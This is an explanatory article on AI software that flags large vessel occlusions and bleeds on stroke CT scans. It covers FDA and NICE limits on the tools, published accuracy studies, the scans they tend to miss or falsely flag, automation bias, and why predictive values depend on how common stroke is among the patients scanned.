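# When clinicians should override stroke-detection AI, and how to escalate and record the disagreement

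## What do stroke-detection tools do, and what are they not meant to do?

Stroke-detection tools are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that analyse CT scans of the brain and alert hospital staff when a scan may show a blocked artery or a bleed. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, reported in a 2023 consultation draft that 99 of the country's 107 stroke units had AI decision support.

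In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 70-year-old woman reaches a small hospital an hour after her right arm and leg stopped working. She cannot speak, and her eyes drift to the left. The emergency physician suspects a clot in a large artery of the brain and orders a scan with injected dye. The stroke-detection software processes the scan and raises no alert, and no radiologist has read it yet. The nearest hospital that could remove a clot is an hour away by ambulance, and the physician must decide whether to call it now or wait. How much weight to give the lack of an alert depends first on what the software's makers designed it to do, which is less than many users think.

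### Stroke and its treatment

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. In the less common kind, a weakened vessel bursts and blood leaks into the brain tissue. The two can look the same at the bedside, and the treatments for a clot would harm a patient with a bleed, so staff scan before they treat. In the usual order described by NICE, staff first use non-contrast CT, a plain scan, to look for bleeding. If there is none, the patient may receive thrombolysis, an injection of a clot-dissolving drug, which should start within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. CT angiography (CTA), a scan of the arteries using injected dye, then shows whether the clot is in a large artery. Such a blockage is called a large vessel occlusion (LVO), and a specialist can often treat it by thrombectomy, passing a catheter up to the clot and pulling it out. NICE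 advises doctors to offer thrombectomy as soon as possible to suitable patients last known to be well within the past 6 hours, and to consider it up to 24 hours.

Thrombectomy is unusually effective. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the current American Heart Association/American Stroke Association (AHA/ASA) guideline, puts the number needed to treat as low as three, meaning that in the best case one more patient benefits for every three treated. Any delay reduces the benefit. Thrombectomy is a treatment for only a minority of patients with acute stroke (the guideline's upper estimates range from 10% to 15%). Only some hospitals offer it, so many patients have to be transferred from the hospital where they first arrive, and transfers often take more than two hours.

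The smaller hospital should not transfer everyone, because a needless transfer takes a patient away from family and fills a bed at the referral centre. It needs a quick way to identify the patients who should go, which LVO software is supposed to provide.

Staff already have one tool for this purpose, the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), a bedside score of severity from 0 to 42. The woman in the example might score about 18. Prabhakaran and colleagues call it the primary tool for initial assessment, but note that it is biased towards the left side of the brain and that its limits in strokes at the back of the brain still need study. A high score is a good reason to suspect an LVO, but a low score does not rule one out.

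### From scanner to report

After a CTA, one copy of the images normally joins the radiologist's reading queue, as it would in a hospital without AI, and another goes to the software. The software may run on a hospital server or on the vendor's.

The software sometimes cannot process the images. NICE found only one published study of such failures, and it covered perfusion scans, a more elaborate type of CT. The software returned no result for 20 of 176 scans (11%) because the patient had moved, metal and bone had streaked the image, or the dye had arrived poorly. NICE's clinical experts thought the rate might be higher in daily practice.

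If the software detects a suspected LVO, it sends a notification to a phone or workstation, and some products also move the scan up the reading queue. If it detects none, the scan keeps its place. In both cases, a radiologist or another trained reader interprets the images and makes the first diagnosis. US regulators call this type of software radiological computer-aided triage and notification (CADt).

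The hospital's notification list determines who sees an alert first. It may well be the stroke physician or thrombectomy specialist on call, before the radiologist has reported the scan. These clinicians differ in how well they can check the alert. According to NICE, an emergency physician, stroke physician, radiographer or radiologist may review a plain CT in the NHS, depending on who is available, but CTA and perfusion scans more often go to radiologists and neuroradiologists. An LVO alert can therefore reach a clinician who does not usually read the kind of scan it concerns. When NICE's assessors reviewed studies of treatment times before and after hospitals installed the software, they often could not tell who had used it, or at what point.

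Here, "no alert" means that the software finished processing the scan and sent no notification. The phone also stays silent if the analysis is still running or has failed, or if the scan never reached the software. To tell these cases apart, the physician in the example has to open the application or the worklist and check that the processed scan is there.

The same products usually also let a specialist at one hospital view images taken at another. Stakeholders told NICE that existing image-sharing systems in England had problems and that the AI products were making up for them. The committee thought that image sharing might be a key source of any benefit from the products. A thrombectomy specialist who opens the shared CTA can find a clot that the algorithm missed.

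### Four kinds of output

The products that NICE assessed produce four different outputs from three different scans. Vendors bundle these functions under one brand, which makes it easy to speak of "the AI" as though it gave a single result.

| Output | Scan | What staff receive | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVO alert | CTA | A flag for a suspected blockage of a large artery | Viz LVO, Rapid LVO, Aidoc LVO |
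| Bleed alert | Non-contrast CT | A flag for suspected bleeding inside the skull | Viz ICH, Rapid ICH, Aidoc ICH |
| ASPECTS | Non-contrast CT | A score of early damage | e-ASPECTS, Rapid ASPECTS, CINA-ASPECTS |
| Perfusion map | CT perfusion | Estimated volumes of dead and of threatened tissue | Viz CTP, Rapid CTP, e-CTP |

One output cannot stand in for another. A plain CT that raises no bleed alert leaves it entirely open whether an artery is blocked.

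ASPECTS, the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score, divides the territory of the middle cerebral artery into ten regions and subtracts a point for each one that shows early damage. A normal scan scores 10, and a low score means much of the territory is already injured. Clinicians scored scans by eye long before software did, so a reader who doubts the software's score can rescore the same ten regions by eye.

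Perfusion maps are harder to check by eye. The software tracks the dye as it passes through the brain and estimates two volumes. The first is the core, tissue that has probably died, which many trials defined as tissue with less than 30% of normal blood flow. The second is all the tissue that the dye reaches late, usually by more than six seconds on a measure called Tmax. The difference between the two is tissue that might still be saved. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that patients qualified for DEFUSE 3, one of the trials that established thrombectomy between 6 and 24 hours, if the core was under 70 mL and the second volume was more than 1.8 times the core and exceeded it by more than 15 mL.

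Suppose the software finds 90 mL of late-filling tissue and a core of 30 mL. The ratio is 3, the difference is 60 mL, and the patient qualifies. If the software had estimated the core at 55 mL, the ratio would have been about 1.6 and the patient would not have qualified. A moderate error in one estimated volume can therefore change the result without anything looking wrong on the coloured map. A failed ratio also does not rule out treatment, since later trials in patients with large cores suggest that these strict criteria exclude some people whom thrombectomy could help.

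### The limits that regulators set

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to health care providers on 11 April 2022 because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know what LVO imaging software was for. In the letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis and to injury or death.

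According to the letter, the software flags scans so that someone will look at them sooner. It provides no diagnostic information, and clinicians should not rely on it for any diagnostic decision. It cannot rule out an LVO, because one "may still be present" when the software raises no flag. Manufacturers design and test each product for particular vessels, so it may not cover every artery. The FDA tells users to check the current labelling or ask the manufacturer which vessels are covered.

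This last warning applies to the woman in the example. Her clot might lie in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1) or in one of the branches beyond it (M2), where tools miss more blockages. If the maker tested the product on M1 but not M2, it was not meant to detect M2 clots, and the lack of an alert is no evidence about whether she has one. The FDA updated the letter in July 2023 to add a newly published study of how LVO tools perform in real use, but did not change its recommendations.

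In guidance HTG708 (formerly DG57), NICE treats the software as support for reviewing and reporting scans, which goes beyond prioritising them. It allows the NHS to use e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz while researchers gather more evidence, and restricts ten other products to research. As conditions of use, a healthcare professional must review the scan, and the hospital should keep the reporting protocols it had before it introduced the software. Professionals should also be cautious about changing their own findings because of what the software shows.

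The reason for the caution is that NICE found no study meeting its criteria that measured how accurately professionals read these scans with the software's help. The accuracy studies it did find tested the software alone, which is not how it is meant to be used.

The FDA would keep a large vessel occlusion (LVO) alert out of the diagnosis altogether, while NICE lets a trained reader consider the output alongside other information. The FDA's position is clearer but probably harder to follow, because a stroke physician who has just seen a suspected LVO alert cannot read the scan as if there had been no alert. Under either approach, someone qualified still has to read the CT angiogram when the software sends no alert, and the lack of one is no reason to delay.

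### Whether 2026 changed anything

The FDA made two decisions on the wider subject in 2026, and neither loosened these limits. In January it revised its guidance on decision-support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. A 2016 US statute exempts some of this software from medical-device regulation, but only if it does not analyse medical images. The revised guidance keeps that condition and names CT as one such image, so software that analyses a CTA is still regulated as a device (FDA, 2026).

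Some stroke software counts as a medical device even though it never analyses an image. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of a program that uses the radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. It counts as a device because it gives a specific directive for a time-critical decision.

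The second decision concerned the CADt class itself. Harrison.ai, a radiology software developer, had asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI, including triage software, from premarket review under certain conditions. The agency refused on 1 April. According to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists looking at the images would readily notice changes in a device that affected its safety. The FDA rejected this argument, answering that for an individual patient, nobody may know the true state of the disease until after the output has led to a misdiagnosis. The agency's refusal to assume that users will catch the software's errors is a reason for caution about relying on "a doctor always checks" as the safeguard.

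Premarket review has continued as before. In September, the FDA cleared another CT triage product, this time for the abdomen, by the usual route (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

### What the stroke guideline asks for

The AHA/ASA guideline of January 2026 replaced the 2018 edition and its 2019 update. For a patient with a suspected LVO who was last known well within 24 hours, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend imaging the brain and the arteries of the head and neck as rapidly as possible, by CT with CTA or by MRI. This recommendation is of the highest class and has the highest level of evidence. Staff should not delay the CTA for a kidney blood test. Primary stroke centres that cannot perform thrombectomy around the clock should be able to carry out vascular imaging quickly and interpret it, and an alert from triage software does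 not count as interpretation.

The imaging recommendations include automated software only for processing perfusion scans and their MRI equivalents. There it "can be useful" (a weaker class of recommendation) for choosing patients for thrombectomy between 6 and 24 hours, if it is immediately available, and for late thrombolysis. Thrombectomy in the first six hours does not require this software, since two of the trials that proved the treatment works selected patients using a plain CT and evidence of an LVO. The woman in the example is one hour into her stroke, so she does not need a perfusion map to qualify.

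In the text supporting these recommendations, the writing group credits detection applications with earlier recognition of large vessel occlusions and faster activation of the stroke team. Elsewhere, the group lists the benefit of AI in recognising and treating stroke among the questions that need more research. None of the recommendations on vascular imaging makes the next step depend on an alert.

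### Override, escalation and automation bias

An *override* is a decision to act differently from what the tool's output suggests, in either direction. If the physician calls the thrombectomy centre even though the tool raised no alert, that is an override. So is cancelling a transfer after a radiologist has examined a flagged scan and found the arteries open. The software officially offers no diagnosis to overrule, but the term is still useful because an alert, or the lack of one, influences what people do next.

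*Escalation* means either bringing in someone more senior or more specialised to help with the current patient, or reporting a fault to those who can correct it for future patients.

*Automation bias* is giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. FDA distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, such as by dispatching an ambulance because of a false LVO alert. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted the action, as the physician in the example would by leaving the CTA in the queue until morning. Stroke care is nearly always urgent, and FDA says urgency makes the bias worse because the user has too little time to weigh other information.

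False alerts come to light sooner than missed LVOs. Experts advising NICE agreed that staff would recognise a false alert before the patient had an unnecessary thrombectomy, though it would create extra work for those who review the scans. They thought a missed LVO would probably be noticed too, for instance when the symptoms persisted. By then, the delay might have made the patient ineligible for treatment.

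## How often are these tools wrong, and on which scans?

Researchers count missed clots and false alerts separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Judging a tool requires both numbers, because a tool that flagged every scan would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

*RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products on the CTAs of 176 consecutive patients who came to a South Korean emergency department with a suspected stroke. Neuroradiologists found an LVO in 53 of them. RAPID CTA, from the US company RapidAI, flagged 44 of the 53, a sensitivity of 83%. It also flagged 13 of the 123 patients without an LVO, a specificity of 89%. JLK LVO, a Korean product, also missed nine patients but raised only five false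 alerts, a specificity of 96%.

These rates depend partly on the cut-off someone chooses for a positive result. RAPID CTA compares the density of dye-filled vessels on the two sides of the brain and sorts the difference into bands, while JLK LVO uses a neural network to produce a probability between 0 and 1, and both need a cut-off. When Ha and colleagues moved RAPID CTA's cut-off from the strictest band to the loosest, its sensitivity rose from 75% to 91% and its specificity fell from 99% to 81%. A vendor can usually reduce misses by loosening the cut-off, but this causes more false alerts.

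### Recent results

*Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested Aidoc's tool on 3,031 emergency CTAs from a region with ten hospitals and compared its results with radiologists' routine reports. Of the 218 scans with a blockage the tool is meant to find, the software flagged 81.7% and the radiologists reported 81.2%. The software found more of the large-vessel blockages than the radiologists did (93% against 87%) and fewer of the medium-vessel ones (76% against 79%), but chance could explain both differences. The software raised 11 false alerts, a specificity of 99.6%.

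The software and the radiologists had nearly identical totals but missed different patients. The software found blockages on 42 scans where the radiologist had missed them, and itself missed 40 of the 218. This is partly due to the study design. Experts reread a scan only if the software or the original report had called it positive or doubtful, so a blockage that both missed was never counted. The true sensitivity of each is therefore probably lower than 80-odd per cent, and their misses overlap more than the figures suggest.

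*Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of CTA software with 10,937 patients and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 52% to 98%, so the average is not a good guide to any one hospital.

Some newer products try to detect an LVO on the non-contrast CT, which is much harder because the clot shows at best as an unusually bright artery. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, pooled ten studies and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 88% for software that used the images alone. Expert readers reached 62% and 86% on the same kind of scan. Zhou and colleagues rate the certainty of this comparison as low because all ten studies were retrospective and about half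 the patients in the typical dataset had an LVO, far more than in an emergency department. Even if these figures are accurate, the software misses about one LVO in five, so it can justify getting a CTA sooner but not skipping one.

Staff at hospitals that bought a tool some years ago may remember different figures from NICE's assessment, which drew on a single study for each of three products. Sensitivity and specificity were 95.4% and 79.4% for Rapid, 91.2% and 85.0% for Viz, and 83.8% and 95.7% for Brainomix. These figures are now out of date, and they were never a sound basis for ranking the products because each study used different patients.

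### Viz against Rapid

Two research groups have compared Viz and Rapid by running both on the same scans, and their results conflict.

*Viz LVO versus Rapid LVO in detection of large vessel occlusion* (Delora, Hadjialiakbari and colleagues) compared the two products on 360 patients, 47 of whom had an LVO according to the radiologist. Both had a sensitivity of 87%, but specificity was 96% for Viz and 85% for Rapid, which works out to about 13 false alerts for Viz and 47 for Rapid. Delora and colleagues worry that so many false alerts would lead staff to ignore the alerts on their phones. HCA Healthcare, the hospital group that supported the research, owns a minority stake in Viz.ai, and one investigator consults for Viz.ai.

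In the DUEL study, by contrast, Rapid outperformed Viz. According to NeurologyLive's *RapidAI Outperforms VizAI in Detecting Large Vessel Occlusion*, the results presented at a conference in 2025 showed that Rapid found 98% of 149 LVOs and Viz found 74%. Rapid's specificity was also slightly higher (94% against 91%). The journal version, published in May 2026, had almost the same counts, with Rapid finding 144 of 147 LVOs and Viz finding 108, according to RapidAI's *DUEL Study Published in AJNR*.

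Two features of DUEL help to explain the reversal. It counted severe narrowing of an artery as an LVO, as well as complete blockage, so some alerts that would be false in another study were correct in this one. Viz also failed to process about 10% of the scans, against under 1% for Rapid. Both products were scored against the same 149 LVOs, so an LVO on a scan that Viz never analysed probably counted as a miss. Counting it that way seems fair from the patient's point of view, but the result then reflects the connection to the scanner as well as the algorithm.

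*Catch More or Call Fewer*, by Alkhaldi, Javed and colleagues, who report no conflicts of interest, pooled 18 studies. Rapid had 85% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and Viz had 75% and 95%. Only five of the 18 studies tested Viz, so this is mostly a comparison between different groups of patients. Still, it fits the more believable half of the results from each head-to-head study, which suggest that Rapid probably catches more LVOs and Viz probably raises fewer false alerts. A hospital that switches vendors should expect the type of errors to change as well as the number.

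### Why the figures disagree

The largest source of disagreement between studies is the definition of an LVO. In *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, Temmen, Becks and colleagues (2023) tested the CINA LVO algorithm on 100 Dutch patients. It found 10 of 13 blockages in the internal carotid artery (the main supply to the front of the brain) and M1, a sensitivity of 77%. Including ten M2 blockages, of which it found two, lowered the sensitivity to 52%. DUEL excluded M2, Ha and colleagues included it, and *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, a study of Viz.ai, classed it as a medium vessel. Anyone quoting a sensitivity therefore needs to say which arteries it covers.

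Case selection matters nearly as much. An earlier test of CINA LVO, *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 98.2%. Before the analysis, the researchers had removed 28 of 406 scans. Some were reasonable to exclude (11 were not CTAs), but others had too little dye, blurring from movement, streaks from metal or part of the head missing. Emergency departments still have to read scans with these problems. Susanti and colleagues list this study's sensitivity and specificity as 76% and 98%, the same figures they give for another CINA study. This looks like a copying error and is one more reason not to treat their average as accurate to the percentage point.

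*Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* tested Brainomix's e-CTA on 545 people with stroke symptoms, whatever their eventual diagnosis, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. These figures are well below those in NICE's assessment but do not contradict them, because the study assessed more than LVO detection. It also included the software's score of the alternative blood supply around a blockage. The result shows that measured accuracy can be much lower when a tool is tested on a wider range of patients and findings.

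Measured error rates also depend on the reference standard, the judgement against which researchers mark the software right or wrong. Delora and colleagues used a radiologist's reading, but radiologists make mistakes. Those in Andersson's region missed almost a fifth of the known blockages. Ha and colleagues used a stronger standard, having two neuroradiologists agree on each case, but they consulted perfusion maps from JLK's software, and JLK employs one of the investigators. This could have slightly favoured JLK, though it can hardly explain why both products failed on the same M2 clots.

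Vendor involvement is common enough to check for every time. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (Dorochowicz, Kacała and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 studies of four leading platforms. Four of the studies had direct industry sponsorship or investigators with formal ties to a vendor. The review also notes that many claims that recent versions are better at detecting small blockages come from the manufacturers. Updates may well have improved the tools, but a published figure describes the version tested, which is often several releases old. In *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Aziz, Sriwastwa and colleagues (2025) complain of a "surprising lack of information" about how the products work and how they perform in unbiased real-world use.

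### Blockages the software misses

M2 is the weak point in almost every study that reports it separately.

| Study | Tool | Internal carotid | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | RAPID CTA | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Ha and colleagues | JLK LVO | 92% | 100% | 30% |
| Temmen and colleagues | CINA LVO | 2 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues (2023), in *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions*, saw the same pattern over a year of routine use: their tool found 31 of 34 M1 blockages and 19 of 38 in M2. The studies that Susanti and colleagues collected give M2 sensitivities anywhere from 13% to 86%. The numbers of patients are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop from M1 to M2 is not in serious doubt.

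The tools miss clots in M2 partly because of their size and partly because blood can reach the branch by other routes. An M2 branch is narrower than M1, and the clot in it may be only a few millimetres long. Neighbouring arteries, called collaterals, can carry blood round the blockage and fill the branch from its far end. That blood contains the contrast dye, so the vessels beyond the clot show up on the scan and the density on that side looks nearly normal. All six LVOs that both products missed in the Korean study were in M2. One patient was a 26-year-old woman whose good collaterals probably hid the clot from both algorithms. JLK LVO does not use RAPID CTA's explicit rule about density, yet it failed on largely the same scans. Ha and colleagues suspect that its neural network learned to rely on similar features.

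Human readers do not necessarily share this weakness. The five radiologists whom Temmen and colleagues tested had an average sensitivity of 86% when M2 blockages were excluded and 87% when they were included. However, they knew which side of the body was affected and that they were in a study. Routine reports in the region Andersson studied did less well on medium vessels, as did the Aidoc tool.

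Many products do not look for blockages in the back circulation, the arteries that supply the brainstem, the cerebellum and the back of the brain. Susanti and colleagues found only one study that measured sensitivity to these blockages, a Swedish test of CINA LVO by Mellander, Hillal and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software*. The sensitivity was 0%. This is hardly a malfunction if the algorithm was not built for those arteries, but a physician relying on it would get no alert about a blocked basilar artery, the main artery of the brainstem. By contrast, Aidoc's algorithm found 79.2% of back-circulation blockages in a study of 1,000 CTAs, according to the company's own summary.

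*AI Software Detection of Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke on CT* examined 1,822 CTAs from one hospital network, on which radiologists found 190 blockages. Forty-eight of these, a quarter, were somewhere other than the end of the internal carotid artery, M1 or M2.

Tools that work by comparing the two sides of the brain can also miss blockages that occur on both sides, because neither side is normal. In the Korean study, RAPID CTA found 75% of these and JLK LVO found all of them, but there must have been very few such patients.

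### Alerts without a new blockage

A severely narrowed artery is the classic cause of a false LVO alert. Less dye gets through, so the vessels beyond it look sparse, and the software flags this as a blockage. Of RAPID CTA's 13 false alerts in the Korean study, five came from conditions that look like an LVO, mostly severe narrowing from disease of the artery wall. This disease is more common in Asian populations, so false alerts may be more frequent among them than European or US studies suggest.

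Calcium in the artery walls is bright on CT, like dye, and Dorochowicz and colleagues link it to false alerts. Delora and colleagues found that heavier calcification in the brain's arteries predicted wrong results from both Viz and Rapid.

The software may also correctly flag a blocked artery in a patient who is not having an acute stroke, because the tools do not distinguish new blockages from old ones. Four of the 53 LVOs in the Korean study were in patients who had not had an acute stroke, and the investigators judged these blockages to be old. The study still counted an alert for any of them as correct.

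Earlier surgery can cause the software to flag the healthy side of the brain. *Rogue AI* (Young, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared RapidAI's output with neuroradiologists' findings on 140 randomly chosen CT angiograms at a New York hospital. One patient had a long-standing blockage of the right carotid artery, and surgeons had joined a scalp artery to the middle cerebral artery to carry blood around it. The bypass made the vessels on the right look so dense that the healthy left side looked sparse by comparison, and the software reported reduced vessel density on the left. A clinician who knew about the operation would have had little trouble interpreting the scan, but the software had no access to the patient's history.

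Young and colleagues found at least one disagreement between the software and the neuroradiologists on 39 of the 140 scans, or 28%. That figure covers four outputs, so it is not the error rate for LVO alerts. The disagreements concerned vessel density on 18 scans, LVO on 14 (10% of all scans), bleeding on 12 and perfusion on four, and some scans had more than one. The series excluded poor-quality images, which would have made the total lower than in routine practice.

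Some false alerts have no visible cause. Experts could not explain five of RAPID CTA's 13 false alerts. Both products tested in Korea flagged a 63-year-old man with a small bleed near the brainstem and open arteries. Staff who cannot explain an alert should not take that as evidence that the tool detected something.

### Dye, movement and scans with no result

A CTA captures dye as it moves through the blood vessels, so poor timing can cause both false alerts and missed blockages. If too little dye has reached the arteries, an open vessel may look blocked, or a real blockage may be hard to see. Dorochowicz and colleagues link poor filling with missed LVOs, and Ha and colleagues list it among the causes of false alerts. If the scan starts late, dye has already reached the veins. According to *Anatomy- and Time-Based Post-Processing with CT Perfusion-Derived Time–Vessel Maps*, these bright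 veins can cause automated detectors to report blockages that do not exist.

A weak heart probably causes errors in the same way, because it pumps the dye towards the brain slowly. Delora and colleagues found that a low ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, predicted errors by both products. Heart disease is also a common source of clots, so patients for whom the tools are less reliable are not rare.

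Movement blurs the vessels on a scan, and metal from dental work, coils or clips causes streaks across them. It is hard to say how much this lowers accuracy, because researchers tend to exclude such scans, as the CINA validation study did. This matters because a restless patient who cannot follow instructions may be having a large stroke.

Sometimes the software produces no result. NICE had a failure rate only for perfusion scans, but Andersson and colleagues now report one for CTA. They found that 227 of 3,031 scans, or 7.5%, had no valid output, and they excluded these scans when calculating the tool's sensitivity. If blockages were as common on those scans as on the rest, the software raised no alert for about 18 more patients who had one. Counting them would lower the share of blockages that led to an alert from 82% to about 75%, which is the more accurate figure for a physician relying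 on the alerts.

### Bleed alerts

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 studies of 13 bleed-detection products. Sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 99.7% and specificity from 83% to 97.7%.

Most of the failures occur because the software looks for bright areas. Fresh blood is brighter than brain on a non-contrast CT, but so are other things. In the series by Young and colleagues, RapidAI flagged a colloid cyst (a benign, protein-filled lump) and a patch of dead cortex from an earlier stroke as fresh bleeds. It also reported bleeding in a patient whose brain had been starved of oxygen, because the swollen tissue had darkened so much that the normal spaces around it looked bright by contrast.

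Older blood fades on a scan until it looks like the surrounding brain. One patient had collections of blood several days old over both sides of the brain, and the software classified the scan as normal. In a patient with stroke symptoms, missing a bleed is more dangerous than a false bleed alert, because the patient could then be given a clot-dissolving drug. A false alert may delay a drug that the patient needs.

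### What staff can check

Each cause suggests a check, and most of the checks need someone who can read the original images.

| Failure | What the output looks like | What staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| Clot in M2 or beyond | No alert | Each M2 branch on the original images, and the matching area on a perfusion map if one exists |
| Clot in the back circulation | No alert | The vessels named in the product's labelling; the basilar, vertebral and posterior cerebral arteries on the images |
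| Clots on both sides | Possibly no alert, because the sides look alike | Each side separately |
| Narrowed or calcified artery | LVO alert | Whether dye passes through the narrow point; earlier scans |
| Old blockage | LVO alert at a real blockage | Earlier scans; whether the symptoms are new and fit that artery |
| Bypass, coil or stent | LVO alert or low vessel density, sometimes on the healthy side | Surgical history |
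| Poor dye timing or weak heart | False alert or no alert | Whether the arteries are well filled, and whether the veins are already bright; history of heart failure |
| Movement or metal | Unreliable result, or none | Blurring and streaks on the images |
| Scan not processed | Silence that resembles "no alert" | Whether the application shows a completed result for this scan |
| False bleed alert | Alert over a bright area | Shape and position of the area; earlier CT or MRI |
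| Missed older bleed | No bleed alert | Crescents along the inside of the skull that match the brain's shade; displaced brain folds |

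## How much should an alert, or its absence, count for one patient?

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool performs on patients whose diagnosis researchers already know. The physician with the 70-year-old woman knows only that the tool raised no alert, and must infer from that whether she has an LVO. The *positive predictive value* is the chance that a flagged patient has an LVO, and the *negative predictive value* is the chance that an unflagged patient does not. Both depend on the tool's error rates and on how common LVO is among the patients scanned.

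*Machine-learning algorithm in acute stroke* (Chan, Sibtain and colleagues, 2022) compared RAPID CTA with two neuroradiologists at King's College Hospital in London, in patients being considered for thrombolysis or thrombectomy. The software produced a result for 88 CTAs, of which 13 showed an LVO, which in this study meant a blockage of M1 or of the end of the internal carotid artery.

| | LVO | No LVO | Total |
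|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| No alert | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 13 | 75 | 88 |

The columns give the sensitivity (12 of 13, or 92.3%) and the specificity (64 of 75, or 85.3%). The rows give the predictive values. Of the 23 alerts, 12 were correct (52%) and 11 were false. Of the 65 scans without an alert, 64 had no LVO (98.5%).

About 15% of the patients had an LVO, so those without one outnumbered those with one by almost six to one. As a result, even a low false-positive rate produced about as many false alerts as the high detection rate produced true ones.

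### Why an accurate tool can raise mostly false alerts

The rarer LVO is among the patients scanned, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection*, collected 87 groups of consecutive patients with suspected stroke. The median share who had an LVO was 84% where stroke specialists had suspected one strongly enough to consider sending patients straight for thrombectomy, 35% among patients selected with ambulance severity scales, 19% among all suspected strokes in hospital and 14% among all suspected strokes before hospital. They then calculated how often alerts from eight commercial tools would be false at these rates. In the specialists' group, between 1 in 142 and 1 in 43 alerts would be false. In the two unselected groups, the range was from 1 in 6 to more than half.

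When LVO is uncommon, a few points of specificity make a large difference to the share of alerts that are correct. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* tested two products on the same 253 scans, 29 of them with an LVO. RAPID LVO had a specificity of 86%, and 45% of its alerts were correct. CINA LVO had a specificity of 98%, and 85% of its alerts were correct, but it found only 76% of the LVOs, while RAPID LVO found 90%.

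Hospitals rarely see predictive values calculated for patients like their own. In studies submitted for regulatory approval, about half the patients typically have the disease, mainly because this keeps the studies small, according to practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). Klontzas and colleagues give the example of a cleared tool for finding unsuspected clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the tool's alerts are false. They advise hospitals to recalculate the predictive values using the prevalence among their own patients, which takes a minute with an online calculator.

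### A tool that worked as advertised

*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when radiologists were not prepared for this effect. Their hospital ran an LVO algorithm in its emergency department for most of September 2021. During that time, 48 patients had a CTA for a suspected LVO, and two of them had an LVO. The algorithm found both, and its specificity was 92%.

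Only 33% of the tool's alerts at one hospital were correct, apparently two of six. The manufacturer had reported a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of 95–98%, but 45–62% of the patients used to calculate that figure had a large vessel occlusion (LVO), compared with about 4% at the hospital. The radiologists concluded that the tool was inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

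Scaringi and colleagues attribute this to the "accuracy paradox", a form of the base-rate fallacy in which people judge a test without allowing for how rare the condition is. They propose telling radiologists the *false discovery rate*, the share of alerts that are false, at a prevalence like their own. At the researchers' hospital, 67% of alerts were false.

The proposal is sensible and takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Two LVOs are too few to establish sensitivity, because a tool that misses one in five would still find both about 64% of the time. The radiologists were also right about what they saw, since most of the alerts they received were false. Knowing the rate in advance would have corrected their expectations without reducing the extra work. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed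 65 radiologists who used a bleed-detection tool. A third agreed that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits, and some of them may have thought so while understanding base rates perfectly well.

### Why "98.5% right" is less reassuring than it sounds

Low prevalence lowers the share of alerts that are correct and raises the share of non-alerts that are correct. If RAPID CTA had never raised an alert at King's, it would still have been right about 75 of the 88 patients, or 85%. The 98.5% should therefore be compared with 85%, not with zero.

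The negative predictive value can also stay high when the tool misses many blockages. In *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke*, the study of 1,822 CTAs, including M2 blockages lowered the tool's sensitivity from 93.8% to 74.6%, but lowered the negative predictive value only from 99.7% to 97.6%. The tool missed about a quarter of the blockages, but those missed cases were a small fraction of all the scans without an alert.

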